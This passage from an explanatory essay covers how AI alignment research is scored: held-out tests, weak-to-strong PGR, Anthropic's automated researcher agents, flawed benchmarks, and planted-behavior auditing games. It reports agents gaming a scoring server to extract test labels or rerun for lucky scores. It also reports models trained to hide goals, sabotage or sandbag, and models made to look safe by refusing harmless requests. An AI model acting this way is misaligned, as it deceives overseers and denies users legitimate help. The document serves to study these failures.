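*A technique census of Phase 1*, which the contestant jamesrahenry compiled in August 2026 with help from a language model, gives some of the reasons. In the cumulant method, a small error in the means passes from each layer to the next without fading, so errors accumulate over 32 layers. In one contestant's measurements, the gain from ARC's version with *K* = 3 fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. With *K* = 4, the program ran out of memory.

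The leading published methods used facts about the networks mainly to sample better. One team ran a quick analysis to find neurons that were almost always off or almost always on, handled those with little computation, and used its samples for the rest. Skye_nygaard and another team independently replaced random inputs with the same 66,048 evenly spread directions. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and only the input's direction has to vary.

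Whether that last method counts as "mechanistic" depends on the definition. It involves no randomness, so it passes ARC's rough test. But it still estimates the average over all directions from the ones already tried, which seems to break Winer's rule.

The census covers only methods that contestants chose to publish. The programs at the top of the public leaderboard had squared errors of a few billionths, about a hundredth of the best published method's error, but the contestants who wrote them had not explained how they work. These programs may use a much better method than any in the census, or they may fit the public networks and reference values too closely. The private run on new networks should distinguish between these possibilities.

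AIcrowd said it made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make cumulant methods more competitive. This makes sense for a sponsor that wants to encourage a line of research, but it changes what a win would mean. Wu and colleagues had already proved that their method beats sampling on wide enough networks of any fixed depth. A mechanistic win in Phase 2 would show that the advantage can reach 16 layers at a realistic width, but it would not change the Phase 1 result at 32 layers.

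An early Phase 2 entry suggests that the winner may combine both approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a program that gives 75 percent weight to an estimate from means and covariances and 25 percent to one from sampling. The paper reports that this blend did better than either estimate alone.

When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still running the Phase 1 programs on private networks. The organizers had planned to announce the overall results on October 1, 2026, but moved the deadline for Phase 2 entries to October 17. According to one contestant's post, the winners would be announced on November 15. So in early October, sampling methods had a provisional lead from Phase 1, and neither phase had a final ranking.

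## Scores on held-out tests

The White-Box Estimation Challenge ranks its final entries on networks that no contestant has seen. Machine learning researchers routinely take the same precaution by setting some data aside as a *held-out test*, developing a method on the rest, and using the held-out data only to score the result.

Anthropic calls a research task *outcome-gradable* if a score on the result decides success, so that nobody has to judge the reasoning behind it. In 2026 the company gave an outcome-gradable alignment problem to a group of AI agents. The agents came close to the maximum score, and some found ways to raise the score without working on the problem.

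### Weak-to-strong supervision

Developers train AI models partly by having people compare a model's answers and reinforcing the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better, but a very capable system might write a million lines of code that nobody can evaluate. Eliciting latent knowledge is a worst-case version of this problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a version they could run experiments on.

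They let a weak AI model play the part of the human supervisor. The question is then whether developers can train a strong model well using only a weaker model's labels. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy, *W*. Then let it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the small model's labels and measure its accuracy, *S*.
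3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels and measure its accuracy, *C*, which serves as the ceiling.

The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent, and the student reaches 75 percent. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A student no better than the weak model gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels gets 1. The score is negative if the student is worse than the weak model. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still be wrong a fifth of the time. The score is very sensitive to the student's accuracy when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. If the weak model were right 78 percent of the time, one extra point of student accuracy would raise the PGR by 0.5.

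A student can beat its teacher because a large model may already understand the task from its earlier training and need the labels only to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and on language tasks it typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80 percent when they also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the teacher. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the least encouraging result because developers use such predictions to align chatbots. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical bounds on the student's error that depend on how good the teacher is and how closely the student fits the teacher's labels.

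### Where the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues point out two differences between their experiment and people supervising a more capable system. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human labels might learn to reproduce human mistakes, like the human simulator in the vault. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. A method could therefore score well in this experiment and fail with human supervisors.

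The large models had also been trained on a lot of human writing, which probably included material close to the test tasks. Nobody has written examples of abilities that no human has, so those abilities may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this with images, using an old image classifier to supervise a newer model that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The newer model still did much better than the classifier.

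The formula is limited because measuring *S* and *C* requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for the tasks that motivate the research. Researchers can plant an answer, as in tests that give a model a hidden objective, but otherwise a high PGR is evidence about questions people can already answer. Researchers have to assume that the method carries over to other questions. The score still lets them find out within hours that an idea does badly.

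### Nine agents and a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's April 2026 experiment. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. Each of the three tasks was a choice between two labels. In the main task, the model picked the better of two chat answers. In the other two, it judged whether a math solution or a piece of code was correct. Every dataset had two held-out tests, one with examples like those in training and one with harder examples or examples from other sources.

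Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then started nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run experiments in its own workspace, share findings and code with the others, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

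The agents had more freedom than the two researchers, who were tuning methods from earlier papers. Each agent also started from a different suggestion, such as looking inside the strong model or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

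One of their methods, which scored 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong. It estimates the probability that each label is right from the teacher's confidence and the strong model's predictions before any training, then trains the student on these estimates. It then repeats the process, using the student's improved predictions in place of the strong model's original ones.

Anthropic tried two of the agents' best methods on the math and coding data, allowing some settings to be adjusted but not the methods. The best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on answers the strong model gave before training, which were much poorer for code.

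A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method used in that trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78. They think that it failed because Sonnet 4's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct any labels, and that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped. One trial of one method cannot rule that out. But the 0.97 score is for one pair of small models and one kind of data, so it gives little indication of how much a developer would gain elsewhere.

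### Raising the score without solving the problem

The task was to get good performance out of the strong model using the weak model's labels, but the server only checked predictions. Wen and colleagues found that agents exploited this in several ways:

- Some agents found accidental patterns in the data that revealed which labels were correct.
- Some repeated a run many times and kept the luckiest result.
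- Some used the scoring server to work out the correct labels of test examples.
- On the coding task, some determined the answers by running the programs, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers changed the setup to block them, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. It also used only the chat data for the main search because agents had found too many shortcuts in the other two datasets.

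Using the same test for every attempt inflates the best score, even in an honest search. Suppose a hundred methods all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and a researcher scores each on 500 questions. Chance alone moves a typical score by about 2 points. If luck affects each method independently, the best of the hundred will score about 75 percent. With a teacher at 60 percent and a ceiling at 80, its PGR would appear to be 0.75 when it is really 0.5. Its advantage over the other methods would disappear on new questions.

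Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions and acknowledge that this made their held-out test part of the search. The best method also transferred to math, which shows that its score of 0.97 was not just luck, but nobody can tell how much of that score came from repeated testing on the same examples.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), applied the same approach to undesirable behavior in trained models. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method they proposed was limited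 to about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each problem. For each benchmark, the study calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. A perfect score may be unattainable, whereas a real model has reached the ceiling used in PGR. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. For three shares, this is the cube root of their product, so 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 give about 0.33, while their ordinary average is about 0.47. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so a method can't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

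The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. When the researchers retrained methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, those methods still worked.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150.

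The agents had a large advantage because they could see a score, fix what had gone wrong and try again about 150 times. The researchers submitted a written proposal and never saw how it did. Feedback matters a great deal when the score is a geometric mean, since neglecting one benchmark reduces an otherwise good idea's score to zero. Only four of the seven problems had a human idea that scored above zero and passed the check on the model's general abilities. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while six researchers' ideas closed 20 percent on average. That compares the best result of a long search with an average of first attempts. The agents' lead over the best single human idea was much smaller.

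Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison either. They suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. They also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as runs where the agents chose their own direction.

### Fresh data, limited feedback and a second measure

Once researchers use held-out data to choose a method, that method's score on the data is no longer independent evidence. Chen and colleagues first used the unseen benchmark to confirm that the leading methods worked, then used it to pick one for further testing. They therefore kept a separate test, Petri, out of the selection. Burns and colleagues had taken a similar precaution in 2023. They often compared results with the correct labels while developing their methods, but they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of this process.

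Burns and colleagues also measured how much it helps to use the correct labels in a small way during training. They stopped training at the point where the student did best against those labels, which a real supervisor could not know. On language tasks, this raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. In August the researchers restricted the kind of feedback instead. Agents submitted a trained model and received overall scores for each benchmark, so they never handled the test questions or sent in individual answers. A second AI system read their code before each run, and another review afterwards flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as attempts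 to cheat. In most of these, the agent had only retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The review would have missed cheating that the agents concealed well, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A second measure should differ from the first in more than its questions. When a team of agents tried to raise scores on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, the method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other, so its gain was specific to the first benchmark.

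Petri differs more from the benchmarks. In this open-source tool, one AI model invents scenarios and talks with the model under test, while another rates the worst behavior from 1 (best) to 10. On almost all of the ten problems, the model trained with the chosen method behaved better than the untrained model. For two problems, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the ranking.

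| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Petri rating, deception | Petri rating, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the conversations came in the lower half of the ranking. From the middle to the top, they got little or no better, even though benchmark scores kept rising. Four methods on each of two problems are too few to establish where the gains stop, but they give developers some reason to doubt that the last few points on a leaderboard reflect real improvement.

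Claude models acted as Petri's auditor and judge, and another Claude model designed the training, so they may share blind spots and Petri is not completely independent of the search. Petri also loses its value as a check once agents start optimizing for it. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, with the Petri score as its target. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the trial had no measure unrelated to Petri, so it is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main study.

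### Wrong answers in the test

A score can also be too low because the test rejects correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of AI programming. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to repair the fault. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, some to check that the fault is gone and others to check that everything else still works.

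OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on a detail that a correct repair did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
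- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for work that the description had not requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

The audit covered only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it still represents about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score at most 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

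A few models could do better than that by remembering the answers. The projects are public, and every model OpenAI examined had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training, so higher scores near the top of the scale increasingly reflected better memory of the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the project's release notes.

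OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Epoch AI had similar trouble with its main FrontierMath benchmark, whose problems, unlike Epoch's open problems, have answers their writers already know. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Mathematicians had written and vetted all the problems. Epoch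 keeps most of them private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but this also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, and a model fails every problem whose stored answer is wrong. If it solves half of the other 90 problems, it fails 55 in all, and fewer than a fifth of those failures come from errors in the key. If it solves 90 percent of the other problems, it fails 19, and more than half of those failures come from errors in the key, so a developer who treats every failure as a weakness in the model will be wrong about most of them.

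### Safety scores that follow general ability

A test with a correct answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a truthfulness test consists of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned more facts will score higher even if it is no more honest, and its developer could present the result as progress in safety.

In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren and co-authors gave each of many language models a general ability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely the results of various safety benchmarks followed it. Scores on many of the benchmarks followed it closely, and also rose with the amount of computation used in training. Such a benchmark can still measure something useful, since people benefit from a model that gets its facts right. But its score would probably have risen anyway as models grew, so a rise is poor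 evidence that safety research achieved anything. Ren and co-authors wanted safety researchers to aim for properties that can be measured separately from general ability.

One way to do this is to compare a model's statements with its beliefs. In 2025 Ren and another group of colleagues released MASK, which the August study used as its benchmark for deception. MASK first uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. For example, a model might answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but name Sydney when a user offers a tip for that answer. MASK counts this as a lie, whereas it treats a model that always answers Sydney as mistaken. Larger models were no more honest by this measure.

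Another way is to compare a model before and after applying a method to it. Chen and colleagues did this, so a more capable starting model could not account for their gains. PGR is also measured within one pair of models, but it depends on which pair is used. In the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, larger students recovered more of the gap with the same method, so a researcher who tries a new method on a larger student may get a higher PGR even if the method is no better.

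Safety scores can also rise when a model becomes less useful, because the easiest way to look safe is to refuse more requests. When teams of agents worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, which tests whether users can trick a model into giving harmful help, some of the resulting models answered as few as 6 percent of harmless requests. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission got 48 on a combined measure of ten kinds of harmful behavior, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too much. The best submission they accepted got 22.

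Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The chosen methods all passed, even though they lowered the instruction-following score on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

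## Planted answers

Researchers need the correct answers to score a method on held-out data, but nobody has them for some questions about AI systems, such as what goal a model is pursuing or how a network computes its output. Researchers can get around this by building a model whose answer they know in advance. They train a goal or an algorithm into the model, hide it from the investigator, and count how often the investigator finds it. They call a model with a deliberately planted behavior a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other animals.

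A method succeeds if its answer matches the planted one. A method that passes has worked on a model that someone deliberately altered, but it may still fail on a model that picked up a bad goal by accident.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, and four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal.

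Developers use *reward models* to score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, and may give an answer a higher score because of some irrelevant feature. The planted goal was to do whatever reward models score highly, whether or not it helps the user. Marks and colleagues also trained the language model to keep this goal secret.

A team won by uncovering the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams did so. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams had several techniques, including *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. Auditors vary in skill, and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

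People cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts and often fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. The key tools were those for searching the training data and looking inside the model. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they may do worse on a new one.

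Researchers can also replay a game themselves when they already know the answer, but this proves little. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team of investigators had to find which of ten models deliberately underperformed on tests. It warns that a technique's success in hindsight is not strong evidence that it would have won the game for investigators who didn't know the answer.

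### Including innocent models

An investigator who knows a model is hiding something can keep looking until something turns up. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, so a test should also count false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and two benign ones. A human auditor had two hours to classify them, using about 2,100 test conversations generated by an automated agent.

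The auditor classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but averaging the scores obscured them, and the auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

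Side effects of the training changed the difficulty of the game. The saboteurs were easier to catch because they also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. They also stood out less because the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. One saboteur, given the start of a sentence about its next deployment, completed it with a plan to insert vulnerabilities, although its training examples were meant to leave out open talk of sabotage. None of the saboteurs had learned to evade an audit, so the result covers only the kind of saboteur that is easiest to catch.

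### AuditBench

A game with one hidden goal provides little evidence about which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that display it or on invented reports that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

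An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model and then submits ten guesses. Another AI model checks whether any of them describes the planted behavior. This test is lenient, since an agent could score by listing common faults. It can also be unfair, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's quirks, and an agent that correctly reports one of those gets no credit for it.

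The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The table gives its average success rate with some of them.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer that somebody else began, with many varied beginnings | 51.6% |
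| Conversations generated by Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

A second AI system wrote the varied inputs for the three best tools. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, the same tools did no better than chat.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Across all tools, it found 51.3 percent of behaviors in the easiest group of models, which had learned from reports and had the weaker training against confessing. It found 22.2 percent in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that look inside the model raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent in the easiest group but lowered it in both groups with the stronger training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

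Some of the successes relied on traces that the training data left in the model. The agent rarely discovered by chatting that a model favored Anthropic researchers. But when the model had to write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A model that had come to favor its makers in some other way might not invent such users.

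A poor score can also be the agent's fault. A sparse autoencoder applied to a model that cheats on programming tests returned features about the format of competitive programming problems. These were a good clue, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers who want to explain how a network computes its output can plant an algorithm instead of a goal. An early tool, Tracr, compiles a short program into the weights of a *transformer*, the kind of network behind language models. The programmer knows exactly which part does what, but the resulting network doesn't look much like a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and it uses only a small portion of its internal activity.

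In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known algorithms. Suppose an algorithm adds its first two inputs and multiplies the sum by the third, and one component is assigned to hold the sum. For the inputs 1, 2 and 5, the sum is 3 and the output is 15. For 4, 4 and 1, the sum is 8. If the researchers copy that component's activity from the second run into the first, a network that follows the algorithm must output 8 × 5 = 40, and training rewards that output.

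A network could pass this test and do part of the computation in components with no assigned role. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activity of those components and trained the network to keep its output at 15. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap always gave the right result on validation data.

An explanation of such a network lists the components that carry out the algorithm, and its score depends on how many of the true components it includes and how many others it wrongly adds. If 5 of 20 components carry out the algorithm and a method lists 6, including 4 of the 5, it has found 80 percent of the true components and wrongly included 2 of the other 15. Scoring methods this way, Gupta and colleagues showed that ACDC, a popular method, was better than a rival called node subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, on networks whose algorithms people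 had worked out by hand, had left this unclear.

InterpBench also compares its networks with ordinary ones trained on some of the same tasks. Disabling the components that ACDC had rejected affected the ordinary networks' accuracy more like it affected that of InterpBench's networks than that of Tracr's. This is useful evidence that InterpBench's networks are realistic, but each performs only one small task. Language models seem to store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity, and networks this simple can't be used to test whether a method can handle that.

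*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted decision rules in language models. Each of its 720 models reads ten facts about a case, such as a car for sale, and answers yes or no according to a rule that uses one to four of the facts. An AI investigator sees ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and must predict the model's answers to 90 other cases.

A second score compares the facts the investigator names with the facts in the rule. Suppose the rule uses oversight level, logging and risk, and the investigator names oversight level, logging, tool access and trust score. Half of the facts it names are in the rule, and it has found two-thirds of the facts the rule uses. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, about 0.57. An investigator can score well even if it gets the rule's thresholds wrong.

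To check that a tool revealed something that plain questions could not, Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that looked inside it. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each fact influences the answer improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words, gave no reliable benefit. Both mostly picked up which facts the model was reading, whether or not the rule used them.

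Pando's answer key covers less than InterpBench's. Zhong and colleagues know which facts decide the answer, but they do not claim that the model works through the rule step by step. A good score therefore shows that a method can predict the model's answers, which is possible without understanding its internal calculations.

### Traces of the planting

Researchers usually plant a behavior by giving a finished model extra training on a single topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this training changes the model's internal activity even on unrelated text. They ran 33 models on ordinary web text before and after the extra training and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few words. They then amplified that difference while the model answered other prompts. One model had been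 trained on false facts about baking. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a method for baking cakes.

An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. The best investigator without it managed 39 percent, even though it could ask ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. Every training example shares a topic, so a model can improve slightly by representing that topic all the time. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no such traces. A tool that depends on these traces would therefore do well on planted behavior and poorly on behavior a chatbot picked up in ordinary training.

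Mixing unrelated text into the extra training greatly reduced the traces, and Minder and colleagues recommend it, but later evidence is less encouraging. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Eight comparisons used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity. Mixing in other data made the quirk harder to find in two of them, easier in two, and about as hard in four.

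The method of planting made a large difference. On average, the oracle revealed the quirk in 41.1 percent of tests, but this fell to 10.8 percent when Szablewski and colleagues instead worked the quirk into the data for one stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise. They also trained fresh models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. The oracle revealed the quirk in 16.3 percent of tests on the fresh models, perhaps because they learn from ordinary-sounding answers and never see the odd documents that taught the original models.

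If natural quirks resemble the ones planted more realistically, most published success rates are too high. I think this is probably the safer assumption for anyone choosing an auditing tool, although the models tested had about a billion parameters and quirks that nobody had trained them to conceal.

### Damage from the planting

Planting can also make a behavior harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested Pando's published models on ordinary conversation and reasoning. With the original model set at 100 percent, a sample of the models that give no explanations scored 86 percent for conversation quality and 47 percent for how natural their reasoning looked. When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no explanation.

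Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with the same rules, using pairs of better and worse answers, and much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's failure in Pando. However, retraining changes several things at once, so the correlations do not prove that the damage hid the rules.

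To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues average the planted model's weights with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × planted weights

The planted behavior is at full strength when *q* = 1 and absent when *q* = 0. At values in between, a researcher can look for a model that still shows the behavior but otherwise acts normally.

### From planted behavior to natural behavior

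Traces make a planted behavior easier to find and damage can make it harder, so simply lowering a success rate doesn't correct for both. Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. both recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways. A tool that finds a behavior regardless of how it was planted is less likely to be relying on one kind of trace.

A planted goal has a short description because somebody wrote one before training began, and the scoring depends on it. A natural tendency that emerged from many sources of training data may have no short description, so two investigators could describe it differently without either being wrong.

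One of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors in tests. It also found behavior in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a state Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". People can confirm a discovery like that by reading the conversations. When the agent finds nothing, the result is much harder to interpret, because its 7-in-10 success rate applies to Claude only if Claude's unknown faults are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

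## Whether alignment as a whole can be given a test for success

An audit can clear one model at one time. People who talk about "solving alignment" mean something much larger, and they rarely say how anyone would know it had been done. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a definition precise enough to divide into conditions, so one can ask who could check each condition and when.

### Carlsmith's four conditions

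Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, is concerned with *superintelligent* AI, which is vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task. On his definition, people solve the alignment problem if they meet four conditions:

1. *Safety*: they avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
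2. *Benefits*: they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases.
3. *Creation*: they build superintelligent AI agents.
4. *Elicitation*: they become able to get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities safely.

People who do not meet the first condition have failed. If they stay safe without building superintelligent agents, as is the case now, they have *avoided* the problem. If they build the agents and stay safe but can use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematical research, they have *handled* it.

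Carlsmith expects a loss of control to involve violence, coercion or flagrant manipulation, so almost anyone could recognize a typical failure on Safety. Success is harder to confirm because a system that hides its plans can look like a harmless one. Observers could establish only that no loss of control has happened yet, which is all the condition requires. Carlsmith accepts that people could meet all four conditions while a rogue system was already loose and about to take over, so a correct verdict of "solved" would not rule out a disaster days later.

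The benefits condition requires only that people could obtain the benefits if they chose to. They could check this by asking for a cancer treatment and testing it on patients, which would take years. If a government used its AI systems only to stay in power, the condition might still hold, but nobody would have shown that it does.

For Creation, testers could compare an AI system with human experts on tasks that are easy to score. But the definition covers nearly every cognitive task, including those where only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one. Testers would run out of qualified judges on the tasks where the system was furthest ahead of the experts.

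Elicitation is probably the hardest to check. Carlsmith's standard is the performance an agent would give if it tried its best to do the task in the desired way. To apply it, a tester has to know how good that performance would be, but an agent that holds back may look exactly like one that lacks the ability. Researchers measured a performance ceiling in the weak-to-strong experiments, but nobody could measure one for a superintelligent system's hardest work.

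Carlsmith leaves these difficulties open on purpose. An earlier version of the essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, states that "strictly speaking, no verification is necessary", since success depends on what the AI systems do and not on whether anyone can prove it. The definition gives a criterion for success but no way to check whether it has been met. That is reasonable for choosing a future to aim at, but a prize committee could not use it. The notes describe going ahead without justified confidence that a system has the necessary properties as a "cross-your-fingers" strategy, and Carlsmith suspects that such strategies will be common.

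### Stricter and looser definitions

The definition also changed between the two versions. The notes required people to elicit "some significant portion" of the benefits from superintelligent agents, while the essay requires them to elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities. Agents that would cure diseases but could not safely help with science in general might meet the first definition but not the second.

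Carlsmith rejects a stricter standard, permanent safety, under which people must be secure against a loss of control forever. This standard fits the ordinary meaning of "solved" better, because it sounds odd to say that somebody solved a problem and then failed at it. But nobody could confirm permanent safety by waiting, since control could still be lost later. Carlsmith rejects the standard for a different reason. He thinks that people who demand this much finality are trying to control the future too tightly, and that safe superintelligent help would put them in a better position to deal with later dangers.

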